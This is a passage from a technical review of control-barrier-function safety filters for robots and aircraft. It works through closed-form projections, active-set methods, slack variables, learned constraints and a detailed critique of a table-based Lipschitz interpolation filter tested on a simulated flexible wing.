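For the cart, a = v/5 and c = αh − v. With α = 1 per second, the inequality in the present state is 1.8u ≤ −8.1. At the policy's command of +1 m/s², the left side exceeds the right by 9.9, so λ = 9.9/1.8² ≈ 3.06. The filtered command is therefore 1 − 3.06 × 1.8 = −4.5 m/s², the same as the QP's.

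If the cart can also accelerate sideways, then a = (1.8, 0). For a policy command of (1, 2), the formula gives (−4.5, 2), which leaves the sideways component unchanged.

The formula divides by ‖a‖², which is zero when the command has no immediate effect on h. For the cart this happens at a standstill, where the inequality becomes 0 ≤ αh and holds for any command. The same is true for every valid barrier function, because by definition some command satisfies the inequality in each safe state, so c cannot be negative where a is zero.

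### Several inequalities

Let u₁ be the cart's acceleration towards the wall and u₂ its sideways acceleration. The wall constraint is u₁ ≤ −4.5. Suppose a pillar also stands diagonally ahead of the cart, and its barrier function requires u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0. The policy's action, (u₁, u₂) = (1, 2), violates both constraints.

An inequality is active if it holds with equality at the QP's solution. If we knew which ones were active, we could treat them as equations and ignore the rest. Mestres and colleagues turn this into a formula for any number of barrier inequalities. Let I be a guess at the active set, A_I the matrix whose rows are the vectors a of the inequalities in I, and c_I the list of their right-hand sides. The multipliers and the command are

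λ_I = (A_I A_Iᵀ)⁻¹ (A_I u_p − c_I)

u_I = u_p − A_Iᵀ λ_I.

With one inequality in I, these reduce to the formula for a half-space. Their general version also lets the designer weight the actuators differently.

The guess is right if it passes three tests. The rows of A_I must be linearly independent, so that the inverse exists. No multiplier may be negative. And the command u_I must strictly satisfy every inequality outside I. There are four guesses for the cart:

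| Inequalities treated as equations | Command (u₁, u₂) | Multipliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | none | violates both |
| Wall | (−4.5, 2) | 5.5 | passes all tests |
| Pillar | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | violates the wall's inequality |
| Both | (−4.5, 4.5) | 8 and −2.5 | safe, but not the closest |

The last row shows why the sign of the multipliers matters. Braking for the wall already satisfies the pillar's inequality by a wide margin. Forcing that inequality to hold with equality makes the cart swerve unnecessarily at 4.5 m/s², and the negative multiplier, −2.5, indicates this error.

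As the cart moves, A, c and the policy's command change, and the active set may change with them. The states that share an active set form a region. Mestres and colleagues prove that the regions cover all the states considered without overlapping, provided that at each of these states the QP has a solution and the active inequalities are linearly independent. The formula changes from region to region, but the command it gives doesn't jump at the borders.

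Engineers have long used a similar idea in predictive control, where they compute the regions and their formulas in advance and store them. Those regions have flat sides because the constraints are linear in both the state and the command. Barrier inequalities are usually nonlinear in the state, so their regions can be curved, and the computer has to invert A_I A_Iᵀ again at each state. If the system, the barrier functions and the policy are all linear, the sides are flat and the computer can store one linear control law per region. The steepest of these laws then gives the filter's Lipschitz constant. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) uses the same structure to study how a filter changes the system's stability.

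### Finding the active set

The formula is cheap, but finding the right active set may not be. With p inequalities there are 2^p possible sets. At most m of them can be active and linearly independent if the command has m components, which reduces the number of candidates to

1 + p + p(p − 1)/2 + …, ending with the number of ways to choose m inequalities out of p.

Two actuators and 10 inequalities give 56 candidates, which a computer can test one by one. In the quadrotor simulation by Mestres and colleagues, the filter sets nine command components under 72 inequalities, so there are almost 100 billion candidates.

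In tests on 500 random problems for each of several sizes, this enumeration was faster than OSQP, a widely used QP solver, when there were many command components and few inequalities. OSQP was faster when there were few components and many inequalities, so a solver may well be faster than the formula for a robot with two motors in a cluttered room.

Their way around the search is to reuse the active set from the last update. The state moves only a little in one sampling period, so it usually stays in the same region. The algorithm works as follows:

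1. Compute λ_I and u_I for the active set I from the last update.
2. If the three tests succeed, apply u_I and keep I.
3. Otherwise, find the new active set by enumeration, with a solver or with a trained classifier, and apply its formula.

The result equals the QP's solution at every update if step 3 always finds the right set. Enumeration always finds it in exact arithmetic. A trained classifier can pick the wrong set, but the tests from step 2 would detect the error.

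The algorithm rarely needed step 3 in the simulations. One test used a linear model of the roll and yaw of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet, with limits on the roll rate, the yaw rate and the accumulated tracking errors. The algorithm searched for a new active set in 8 of 3,000 updates, by enumeration rather than with a solver. With the three quadrotors, it called the solver in 112 of 2,000 updates and was on average 6.74 times as fast as solving the QP at every update.

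Mestres and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent to reach a goal among circular obstacles, with the filter active throughout. Reusing the active set made the average training iteration considerably shorter, and the gain grew with the number of obstacles. This speedup makes *CBF-RL*, the training method they built on, practical with more than one barrier inequality.

These averages don't guarantee that every update will meet its deadline. In the 112 updates in which the quadrotors' active set had changed, the computer ran the tests and then the solver, which took longer than running the solver alone. These slower updates may also come at bad moments, since the active set tends to change when a machine meets a new obstacle. An engineer who has to guarantee the worst-case computation time still has to certify the solver. The aircraft's filter avoids this because it never has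 to test more than a small, fixed number of candidates.

### Starting from the violated inequalities

Another natural guess is that the active inequalities are the ones the policy's command violates. This guess requires no memory of the last update. Goel (2026) works out when it is right in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*.

Let V be the set of violated inequalities, and assume that their vectors a are linearly independent. Goel's main theorem is that u_V is the exact QP solution if and only if it satisfies all the inequalities and none of its multipliers is negative. This follows because the formula for u_V already satisfies the other KKT conditions. The computer can therefore check whether u_V is exact after computing it.

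The two conditions rule out different errors. In the example with the wall and the pillar, the multiplier condition fails because the policy's command violates both inequalities but only the wall's is active at the exact answer. The other condition can fail if the pillar is replaced with a vehicle behind the cart and to one side, whose barrier function requires u₁ + u₂ ≥ −2. The policy's command, (1, 2), then violates only the wall's inequality. Correcting for the wall alone gives (−4.5, 2), which violates the vehicle's inequality because the sum is −2.5. The exact answer is (−4.5, 2.5), where both inequalities are active.

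Goel also identifies cases in which the guess cannot fail. If the inequalities' vectors a are all at right angles to each other, correcting for one inequality doesn't affect the others. If the policy's command violates only one inequality, the guess is right whenever that inequality's vector makes an angle of at most 90° with each of the others, because the correction then never moves the command closer to another boundary. Designers have to check the angles between these vectors rather than between the walls of the room, because a box-shaped safe set does not necessarily produce a box-shaped set of safe commands.

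When the check fails, Goel's filter uses enumeration or a solver. In a simulation, a point mass steered around two circular obstacles to a goal 10 m away. For part of the trip, the quick correction satisfied both obstacle inequalities but had a negative multiplier, so the filter had to search for the closest command. Its commands stayed within one ten-millionth of a standard solver's.

The average time per update fell from 658 to 17 microseconds, a factor of 38.7. The slowest update fell from 20.1 to 3.8 milliseconds, a factor of only 5.3. Goel cautions that the speed-up depends on the solver and the hardware. The problem also has only two inequalities and two command components, which leaves just four candidates to test, so the result is weak evidence of how fast the method would be in a crowded environment.

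A filter could apply the same test to two first guesses, the violated inequalities and the last active set, before it starts a longer search.

### When no allowed command is safe

The formulas so far assume that the QP has a solution. Suppose a second cart follows the first so closely that its barrier inequality forbids braking harder than 3 m/s². The wall constraint requires u ≤ −4.5 and the follower constraint requires u ≥ −3, so no command satisfies both. A filter that applies the half-space formula to the wall constraint alone will output −4.5 without any warning of the conflict.

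Full enumeration does detect the conflict. If the QP has a solution, at least one linearly independent set of inequalities must pass the tests, so if every candidate fails, there is no solution. This assumes exact arithmetic, so Autenrieb and colleagues propose checking the constraints with verified floating-point calculations and reporting that a command is certainly feasible, that the problem certainly has no solution, or that rounding errors leave the case unresolved.

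Combining several barrier functions into one doesn't remove the difficulty. Mestres and colleagues note that the combined function may define a smaller safe set than necessary and that the resulting QP may still have no solution.

Actuator limits cause conflicts even with a single obstacle. The function h = d − v²/(2b) avoids them because it includes the braking rate b, so full braking satisfies its inequality whenever h ≥ 0. But writing that function requires knowing how the machine stops, so for complicated machines a designer may prefer to start from the distance alone, h = d.

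With h = d, dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the command. The usual remedy is a high-order barrier function, which puts the condition on the second derivative. Goel uses

d²h/dt² + 4 dh/dt + 4h ≥ 0.

For the cart, this becomes u ≤ 4(d − v). In the present state the right-hand side is zero, so the cart coasts for one period. At the next update the filter brakes at 3.6 m/s². At the one after that, the cart is 7.22 m from the wall at 8.64 m/s, and the formula gives −5.7 m/s², which exceeds the braking limit of 5 m/s². If the software cuts this to −5, the cart needs 7.46 m to stop and hits the wall at 1.6 m/s. The formula correctly solves its optimisation problem, but that problem does not include the braking limit. With stronger brakes, the same filter would have braked at up to 7.1 m/s² and the cart would never have touched the wall.

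Clipping the result to the motors' limits can fail even when a safe command exists. Suppose two motors share the cart's acceleration, each contributing between −2.5 and +2.5, and the policy's command is (2, −1). Their sum must be at most −4.5. The half-space formula subtracts 2.75 from each, giving (−0.75, −3.75). Clipping the second motor to −2.5 leaves a total of −3.25, which is too little braking, although the first motor could brake harder. The correct command is (−2, −2.5), which keeps the second motor at its limit and makes up the difference with the first.

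Autenrieb and colleagues' algorithm redistributes the work in this way and, in the cases it covers, finds the exact QP solution in at most n passes for n actuators. For one inequality with separate limits on each actuator, a simple test also shows whether a solution exists. The test sets every actuator to the end of its range that makes a·u smallest. If a·u still exceeds c, no allowed command is safe.

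For some linear systems, clipping solves the QP exactly. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) considers barrier inequalities that share directions in the space of commands. It establishes which cost weights make the QP's solution equal to clipping along each independent direction, and adds a certificate that the problem stays feasible throughout a given region. The weights define which safe command is closest, so the designer has less freedom to choose that definition but gets a very simple filter.

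### The price of slack variables

A common way to make sure that the QP always has a solution is to add a slack variable s, an amount by which the filter may break the inequality at a cost:

minimise ½‖u − u_p‖² + ½ρs² subject to a·u ≤ c + s.

The designer chooses the weight ρ. Slack helps when the strict problem has no solution. If a gust pushes the cart to h = −0.1 at 9 m/s, the strict inequality with α = 1 requires braking at 5.06 m/s², which exceeds the command limits, so a solver would return an error. With slack, the filter can still output a braking command within those limits.

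But the filter may also use the slack when it doesn't need to. In the cart's original state, where 4.5 m/s² of braking satisfies the inequality, ρ = 1 gives a command of only −3.2 m/s². If the filter keeps braking this way, after 0.4 s the cart can no longer stop in time. With ρ = 100 the command is −4.48 m/s², much closer to −4.5, but at the edge of the safe set the filter still brakes slightly less than it must. The proof that h stays non-negative does not apply for any finite ρ.

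Mestres and colleagues used slack variables in their aircraft simulation to guarantee that the QP had a solution. The outputs stayed within their limits in the simulation, but this does not follow from the barrier-function theorem. Their formula solves the relaxed QP exactly, which does not establish that the system is safe.

### Networks that satisfy the inequalities by construction

The filters described so far are separate from the policy. Designers can also make the projection the last layer of the neural network and train everything together, so that the policy learns with the correction applied. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose such a layer, called CAffNet-Lite, in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*.

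The layer outputs the network's raw command unchanged if it satisfies all the inequalities, including the command limits. Otherwise it treats various subsets of the inequalities as equations and solves each subset for a candidate command. It discards any candidate that violates another inequality and outputs the remaining candidate closest to the raw command. If a safe command exists and the limits bound every actuator, at least one candidate always remains, because some candidates are corners of the region of safe commands, which are safe whatever the raw command was.

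The original CAffNet tries subsets of the inequalities of every size up to m, the number of command components. The Lite version tries only single inequalities and subsets of size m. With three command components and 10 inequalities, this reduces the number of subsets from 175 to 130. With two components, both versions try the same subsets, because the only possible sizes are one and two.

Leaving out the middle sizes could exclude the best command. To compensate, a second trained network can shift each candidate along its boundary, so the layer doesn't have to project at a right angle. Another network adjusts the barrier inequality by replacing the fixed α with a function of the state. The α term is still zero when h = 0, so the inequality doesn't change at the edge of the safe set.

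Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. An ordinary network trained with penalties for unsafe commands violated constraints in 2.67% of the test cases, while CAffNet-Lite had no violations. CAffNet-Lite's average deviation from the original controller's commands was 226, compared with 379 for the QP filter with a well-chosen α and 1,095 with a poor one. Much of this advantage probably comes from the trained α, which a QP filter could also use. The results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 95.

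CAffNet-Lite was only slightly faster than the QP filter with the better α, taking 11.3 s on the test set compared with 13.6 s. The ordinary network took 0.44 s. The layer avoids an iterative solver, but testing many subsets also takes time. In a second test, on a fixed-wing aircraft with three command components, CAffNet-Lite was faster than CAffNet but had a higher average cost after the same amount of training.

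As with the QP, the guarantee holds only if the barrier function is valid and a safe command exists in every state. The network's output can jump when a different candidate becomes the closest, so the proof uses Filippov solutions, which allow discontinuous commands.

### Learning the half-space from data

All these methods need a model of the machine and a barrier function to calculate a and c. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network to output a and c directly. The discriminating hyperplane is the boundary a·u = c, which separates the commands the filter may use from those it may not.

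The supervised method starts from a known invariant set. It samples thousands of states in the set, tries several hundred commands in each, and holds each command for a short lookahead time. If the system is still in the set at the end, the command is labelled "safe". The network then learns to separate safe commands from unsafe ones, and training penalises classifying an unsafe command as safe five or ten times as heavily as the opposite error.

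For the cart, a lookahead of 0.1 s puts the boundary at u = 0, because coasting for one period only just keeps the cart in the invariant set. With 0.5 s the boundary moves to −3.9, and with 1 s to −4.3. A longer lookahead makes the cart brake earlier. Lavanakul and colleagues observed the same effect on a simulated vehicle with the same three lookahead times. They warn that a very long lookahead can make the filter too cautious or leave it with no command.

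A small, hand-chosen margin shifts the learned boundary towards the safe side to allow for prediction errors. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't prove safety without a bound on the network's error. In a cart-pole balancing test, the supervised filter produced no violations in three tasks without retraining. The invariant set for this test was designed by hand and checked only by simulating trajectories from many starting points.

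For machines with no known invariant set, they instead train the network with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the machine stays within its constraints. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motors, this filter allowed about as many constraint violations as PPO-Lagrangian, an established method that trains for performance and safety together. The new policy also visited states that were rare in the filter's training data, which made the filter less reliable.

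This filter still solves a small QP if the machine has several actuators with limits, because the command must lie both in the half-space and within the limits. With one actuator, the half-space formula and a check of the limits are enough. The same holds for other filters that learn a single linear inequality. In *Deep QP Safety Filter*, Kim and Kim (2026) use no model of the machine. They train one network to estimate how safe each state is, in the sense of reachability analysis, and another to estimate how that value changes. These estimates supply the constraint of a QP. The convergence proof applies to an idealised exact setting. In experiments, the filter substantially reduced failures early in training but did not eliminate them.

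He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, learn a function Q(x, u) that evaluates the state and the command together, and restrict it to a quadratic form in u so that the online problem is convex. If the error in Q is at most Δ throughout the working region, they can guarantee safety and a solution to the online problem at every update, provided that the true function describes a contractive set with a margin of at least 2Δ. Restricting Q to a quadratic form tends to increase Δ, which requires a more cautious filter.

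*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* uses a network whose layers are a fixed number of solver iterations with trained parameters. These iterations do not have to converge to the solution of a QP that an engineer wrote, so safety depends on verifying the trained network.

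## Interpolating stored safe actions and checking them with a Lipschitz bound

A filter can also avoid using a solver by looking up stored commands. The designer works out safe commands for many states in advance, and at each update the computer finds the stored states closest to the current one and averages their commands. Kostelac and colleagues designed such a filter and tested their controller in simulation on a flexible aircraft wing in gusts. The filter needs no barrier function, but it relies on the assumption that a command that is safe in one state is still safe in a slightly different one. A Lipschitz bound on the dynamics is meant to justify this assumption.

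### Filling the table

The stored commands come from training. For each of many sampled states, a predictive controller computes a range of commands that satisfy the constraints, and the learned policy may only output commands within that range. For the cart in its current state, the safe range is −5 to 0 m/s², so a policy trained this way would never have learned to output +1 m/s². Training happens offline, so the predictive controller can plan much further ahead than it could in flight.

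Kostelac and colleagues learn the policy as a table using tabular Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores the estimated value of commands instead of training a neural network. They fix the gust for each sampled state, so each command has only one outcome and a single trial is enough to evaluate it.

*Constraint Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aeroelastic Aircraft* (Kostelac, 2025), a master's thesis containing an earlier version of the work, gives the details for the wing. The program draws a million states at random. For each one, it estimates the gust that would explain the state, then runs the predictive controller separately for that gust, one 25% stronger and one 25% weaker. The smallest and largest of the three resulting commands become the ends of the range. The program tries 1,000 commands between them and keeps the three that score best across the three gusts.

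The safety check also requires the state that each command led to, so the filter works with triples (x̄, ū, x̄⁺) of a state, the command applied there and the state one sampling period later. Only triples whose next state satisfies all the constraints may enter the table. The triples omit the gust because the aircraft cannot measure it in flight.

### The monotonicity assumption

The predictive controller verifies the two ends of the range, but the policy may choose any command in between. Kostelac and colleagues justify this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that each state variable moves in only one direction as the command increases. Each variable's next value under an intermediate command then lies between its next values under the two extreme commands. If the constraints are separate upper and lower limits on each variable, and the next states under both extreme commands satisfy them,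 then the next state under any intermediate command does too.

The cart meets the assumption because a higher u always means a higher next speed and a shorter next distance. If the limits on both hold after u = −5 and after u = 0, they also hold after u = −3.

A car can violate this condition. Beyond a certain steering angle the front tyres slide, so the car turns hardest at a moderate angle. Gentle and extreme steering might both keep the yaw rate within its limit, while an angle between them pushes the yaw rate above it.

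The argument can also fail when the response is monotonic but the constraints aren't simple limits. Suppose a pillar stands directly in front of the cart. Accelerating sideways at −3 or +3 m/s² takes the cart past the pillar, but the average of the two commands is 0, which makes the cart hit it.

Kostelac and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for machines with strong nonlinearities or several interacting inputs, and recommend more conservative methods for them, such as reachability analysis. Kostelac writes in the thesis that the general conditions are "not uniformly satisfied" even for their wing, mainly because of the aerodynamic forces and the nonlinear stiffness, so he examines the wing's state variables one at a time. The argument works because the command acts only through the flap. The flap angle follows the command smoothly, and both the lift and the twisting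 moment change in proportion to the flap angle. He also neglects the higher-order terms of the motion, after checking that the largest of them is at most 2% of the terms he keeps.

### Averaging the neighbours' commands

At run time, the computer measures the state x and finds the nearest stored states. The new command is a weighted average of their commands:

u* = Σ p_j ū_j, with p_j proportional to 1/(|x − x̄_j| + ε).

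The weights p_j add up to 1, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A stored state 0.1 away gets about three times the weight of a state 0.3 away. The wing's controller uses the five nearest states.

Suppose the cart is 9 m from the wall and moving towards it at 9 m/s, and the table has two entries near this state. The stored command is −3 m/s² at 9.5 m and 9 m/s, and −5 m/s² at 8.5 m and 9 m/s. Both entries are equally far from the present state, so the filter averages their commands and applies −4 m/s². One period later the cart is 8.12 m from the wall and moving at 8.6 m/s, which leaves 0.72 m more than it needs to stop.

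This average is safe, but averaging alone doesn't guarantee safety, as in the pillar example. The filter has to limit how far the next state can be from states known to be safe.

### The one-step bound

Let f(x, u) be the rate at which the state changes. Over one short sampling period, the present state and the stored one move approximately to

x⁺ = x + T·f(x, u*) and x̄⁺ = x̄ + T·f(x̄, ū).

Subtracting one from the other gives

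x⁺ − x̄⁺ = (x − x̄) + T·(f(x, u*) − f(x̄, ū)).

Now suppose that f has Lipschitz constants Lx for changes in the state and Lu for changes in the command. Then

|f(x, u*) − f(x̄, ū)| ≤ Lx·|x − x̄| + Lu·|u* − ū|.

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

|x⁺ − x̄⁺| ≤ (1 + T·Lx)·|x − x̄| + T·Lu·|u* − ū|.

The existing gap between the states may grow by a factor of 1 + T·Lx. The difference between the commands adds to it, but only for one sampling period.

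For the cart, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u. If we again treat a metre and a metre per second as equal units, both constants are 1. Each of the two stored states is 0.5 away, and each stored command differs from the average by 1, so the bound is 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.65. The true gap between the next states is 0.505 in both cases, so the bound holds and is not very loose.

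For each neighbour, the filter compares the bound with the margin, which is the distance from the stored next state to the edge of the safe set. If the bound is no larger than the margin for every neighbour, the filter passes the command. Otherwise a fallback takes over, which may apply a conservative default command, retrain the policy on the current state or add new entries to the table.

If the cart's safe set is the invariant set h ≥ 0, the two stored next states lie 0.51 and 0.20 inside it. Both margins are smaller than the bound of 0.65, so the filter rejects the command of −4, although it is safe. If a denser table has stored states at 9.1 m and 8.9 m, both at 9 m/s, with commands of −3.8 and −4.2, the average command is still −4 but the bound falls to 0.13. The margins are now 0.39 and 0.33, so the filter accepts the command.

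The test is stricter than necessary, because a single passing neighbour would be enough. If the next state is within 0.13 of a point that lies 0.39 inside the safe set, it is safe regardless of the other neighbours. Because the filter requires all of them to pass, it can reject a safe command when just one neighbour is too far away or too close to the edge of the set.

The Lipschitz bound is unnecessary for some machines. The cart's next state depends linearly on its state and command, and its invariant set is convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Because the present state is halfway between the two stored states, the next state under the average command is halfway between the stored next states, and is therefore safe however far apart the entries are. This works whenever the present state equals the average of the stored states, using the same weights as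 for the commands. Weights based on distance do not generally have this property.

### From the bound to the check

The derivation above is sound if both constants are large enough and T is short enough for the approximate motion to be accurate. However, the filter's check uses a different formula, which has several problems that Kostelac and colleagues do not discuss.

Engineers usually specify limits for each state variable separately, so the filter calculates one bound per variable. For variable i it is

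δ_i = (1 + T·L_i)·|x_i − x̄_i| + T·Lu·|u* − ū|.

This formula includes the gap in variable i but not the gaps in the other state variables. Suppose a stored state has the same distance and command as the cart, but a speed 0.5 m/s lower. Both terms for the distance are zero, so the filter treats the next distances as identical. The cart actually travels 0.05 m further in one period, which the check misses because it ignores the coupling between speed and distance.

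The definition of L_i doesn't repair this. The filter finds L_i by changing variable i slightly and measuring how much the whole of f responds. The bound needs the reverse, namely how much component i of f responds to a change in each of the variables. If L_ij is the constant for the effect of variable j on component i, and L_iu the one for the effect of the command, a correct version is

δ_i = |x_i − x̄_i| + T·Σ_j L_ij·|x_j − x̄_j| + T·L_iu·|u* − ū|.

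For the cart's distance this gives 0 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 m, as it should. Kostelac's thesis uses the gap over the whole state in each variable's check, which is more cautious and gives at least 0.5 here.

The filter also mixes units. It divides each component of f by a typical size before calculating Lu, so that large quantities don't dominate, but then combines this rescaled constant with gaps and margins in ordinary units. If a component's typical size is 100, its command term comes out 100 times too small. Rescaling all the states and margins in the same way would make the formula consistent, but the published equations don't do this.

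(The published formula for the margins also needs a charitable reading. Taken literally, it gives zero for any box-shaped safe set with two or more dimensions. It presumably means the distance from each variable to its own limits.)

### The same gust twice

The derivation compares the two motions under the same disturbance. In flight, the gust will differ from the one in training. If w is the present disturbance, w̄ the one behind the stored triple and Lw the corresponding Lipschitz constant, the bound needs another term:

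T·Lw·|w − w̄|.

Suppose wind pushes the cart towards the wall with an extra 1 m/s², but the stored triples come from still air. With Lw = 1, the term is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, and the bound rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

Kostelac and colleagues argue that the table is robust because it contains only transitions that satisfied the constraints under representative disturbances. But a transition that was safe in one gust may not be safe in another. They also define the margin with a safe set that is meant to hold for every disturbance. This set defines which next states are safe, but the filter still can't tell which of them the current gust will lead to. Because it doesn't know the gust, it would have to use the largest difference that can occur.

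### A model at run time

The deployed filter needs a model of the machine to compute its Lipschitz constants, although Kostelac and colleagues describe it as needing no access to one after deployment. At every update, the computer changes the command and each state variable slightly and calculates how f responds, which requires a model of f and a value for the disturbance.

This takes little computing time, as the wing needs only about seven evaluations of f per update. But a computer that can evaluate f can also predict the next state with a single evaluation and check whether it is safe. This direct prediction has no state gap to cover and needs no table. For the cart, it would have accepted the −4 that the Lipschitz check rejected.

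The check becomes useful again if the designer finds constants in advance that hold throughout the working region. The computer then needs only the triples and a few fixed numbers. These constants are larger, so the filter rejects more commands. But the guarantee is stronger, because the response to a small change at one point can be weaker than the steepest response between the present state and a stored one. Kostelac and colleagues leave finding such constants to future work.

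### One safe step is not enough

Passing the check means that the next state lies in the safe set, but the machine is guaranteed to stay there only if the set is invariant. If the safe set were d ≥ 0, for example, the state that follows the policy's acceleration of +1 m/s² would pass easily, with a margin of about 8 m. Kostelac and colleagues require the stored next states to satisfy the constraints but do not prove that the set they use is invariant.

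Using a long-horizon predictive controller during training helps because each of its commands begins a plan that respects the constraints for some time. At run time, however, the filter applies an average of commands from several different plans and checks only the first step.

A one-step prediction shows almost nothing about a command's effect on the wing. The command first changes the flap angle, which changes the lift, then the wing's speeds and finally its position. In the one-step formula, the next plunge (the wing's vertical displacement) and the next pitch angle are the same for every command, so the check cannot distinguish good commands from bad ones with respect to the plunge and pitch limits. In training, Kostelac holds each command for two periods because a single step "fails to capture this effect", but the run-time check still uses a one-step prediction.

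Even with an invariant set, the next state may have no usable neighbours. When the cart reaches the edge of its set, it has to brake fully, and full braking keeps it at the edge. The stored next states there have zero margin, so the check fails unless the cart's state exactly matches a stored one. The fallback must therefore take over before the cart reaches the edge.

If the fallback is full braking, the filter becomes a switch to a backup controller and inherits that method's safety proof, provided that the switch comes in time. Retraining the policy is a much weaker fallback, because the cart would have only 0.1 s for it and the wing 0.001 s. In Kostelac's version for the wing, the computer runs the predictive controller to find a safe range, tries 201 commands within it and simulates each for two periods. This brings back the online optimisation that the table was supposed to avoid, and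 does so when the machine is in an unfamiliar state.

### Lipschitz interpolation as a learning method

"Lipschitz interpolation" usually refers to a different method, which learns an unknown function from samples. Suppose we know the cart's stopping distance only at 8 m/s (6.4 m) and 9 m/s (8.1 m), and that it changes by at most 2 m for each 1 m/s. At 8.5 m/s it is then at most 6.4 + 1 = 7.4 m and at least 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 m. The method estimates 7.25 m, the middle of this interval, while the true value is 7.225 m.

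*Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses how such estimates converge when the samples contain bounded noise, and applies the results to controllers that learn while they follow a trajectory. Under an assumption about the control law, the tracking error settles to a fixed point. This stability result does not guarantee that the machine stays within its constraints.

The same idea could still improve a table-based filter. Each triple is a sample of the function that maps a state and a command to the next state. With Lipschitz constants fixed in advance, each neighbour limits the next state to a region, and the next state must lie in all of these regions. A filter could test only the small region where they overlap, whereas the check by Kostelac and colleagues tests each neighbour's region separately.

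### The wing simulation

The test system is a simulated wing section that can move up and down (plunge) and twist (pitch). Its five state variables are the plunge, the pitch angle, their rates of change, and the flap angle. The controller sets the flap 1,000 times a second. Without control, the wing's oscillations grow without limit in nearly every run. Each run lasts 10 s, with turbulence for the first 5 s and calm air for the rest.

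Kostelac and colleagues compared three controllers over 1,000 runs with random gusts: a predictive controller that optimises at every update, a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone, and their own hybrid, which combines the interpolation filter with a policy trained within the predictive controller's ranges. The table gives the average peak and settling time for the plunge and for the effective angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing, including gust effects). The last column gives the median change in the flap command between updates, as a share of the largest change allowed.

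| Controller | Peak plunge | Plunge settles | Peak angle of attack | Angle settles | Flap change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 8.0 mm | 2.47 s | 2.28° | 0.83 s | 0.62% |
| Learned | 8.1 mm | 3.77 s | 2.18° | 2.73 s | 100% |
| Hybrid | 6.9 mm | 2.02 s | 1.73° | 0.98 s | 3.43% |

The hybrid had the lowest peaks and the fastest recovery in plunge. It also had the fewest large plunge excursions, about 3.1 per run, compared with 4.8 for the predictive controller and 4.0 for the purely learned policy. The predictive controller steadied the angle of attack better after the gusts and moved the flap far less. The learned policy moved the flap as fast as it could at almost every update.

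However, the predictive controller was at a disadvantage. Kostelac reports that it could plan only 0.02 s ahead when running in real time, while the wing's main oscillations take between 0.2 and 2 s. The hybrid had learned from a predictive controller that planned much further ahead. The comparison fairly demonstrates what offline planning can achieve, but it is not evidence about the safety filter.

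The thesis reports that the hybrid satisfied all constraints in all 1,000 runs, while the journal-style paper gives no rate of constraint violations. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 0.3%.

It is also a mild test, because almost any stabilising controller would have kept the wing within the limits on plunge and pitch. According to the thesis, the predictive controller's limits were 100 mm and 30°, and the wing's average peaks were 7 mm and less than 2°. The limits that mattered were those on the flap. The violations Kostelac describes for the purely learned policy were flap commands beyond what the actuator could do, and a filter can check those directly without a Lipschitz bound.

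The main runs used turbulence with an intensity of 1 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, stabilisation failed in about half of the runs, and at higher intensities failure was nearly certain. Kostelac attributes this to the physical limits of the wing and its actuator rather than to the controllers. If he is right, those runs had no safe command for a filter to find.

### Eight milliseconds of delay

In the simulation, each flap command takes effect 8 ms (eight updates) late. The theoretical analysis covers only the next two updates, which account for the time the flap needs to respond to a command but not the delay before the command reaches it.

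For longer delays, Kostelac and colleagues suggest replacing T in the bound with N·T if a command stays in force for N periods, and enlarging the Lipschitz constants. For the cart, N = 8 raises the bound from 0.65 to 1.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7, even before enlarging the constants to cover growth over several steps. But this substitution models a command that lasts longer, whereas a delayed command takes effect after earlier commands have moved the machine to a different state.

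Kostelac explains that each simulated controller estimates where the wing will be after the delay and chooses a command for that predicted state. This is sensible, but the next gust is unknown, so the prediction will be slightly wrong. The error adds to the state gap, and the bound has no term for it.

### Did the simulation use the Lipschitz check?

The thesis leaves some doubt about this, because the run-time test in its detailed list of hybrid controller settings is simpler than the Lipschitz check. The computer starts the online search for a new command if the nearest stored state differs from the present one by more than 1% of the full range in any variable. Each table entry contains a state (the five variables plus two accelerations) and its three best commands, but no next state, so the computer cannot measure the margins that the Lipschitz check requires unless it recalculates the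 next states.

Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often the fallback acted. Kostelac and colleagues expect it to act very rarely because the training states cover the operating range densely, but a rough count suggests otherwise. Even ignoring the two accelerations, a box that extends 1% of the range to either side in each of five variables fills only 0.02⁵ of the region, about three parts in a billion. If a million stored states were spread evenly, such a box would contain 0.003 of them on average.

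The real table is denser near the centre, where the wing spends most of its time. Each new command the search finds is added to the table and covers the updates that follow, so the search doesn't have to run every time. It may still have run often enough to supply a good part of the safe commands.

The thesis gives average runtimes on a desktop computer of 11.1 s for the predictive controller, 7.9 s for the learned policy and 10.7 s for the hybrid, but calls them "not definitive" and doesn't explain what they include. If each figure is the time for one 10 s run, including the simulation of the wing, the hybrid needed 1.07 ms for each 1 ms update and was only 4% faster than optimising online.

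Looking up neighbours also takes time. Comparing the current state with every entry would take a billion distance calculations a second. A search tree avoids most of them, but its search time varies from state to state, so an engineer would have to bound it, as they would a solver's.

Neither document reports a run of the same hybrid controller with the filter switched off, which would show how much the filter contributes. The purely learned policy cannot provide this comparison because it was trained without the predictive controller's ranges or the accelerations. The good results in the table may therefore come entirely from the training.

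## Finding a Lipschitz constant and certifying a filter from samples

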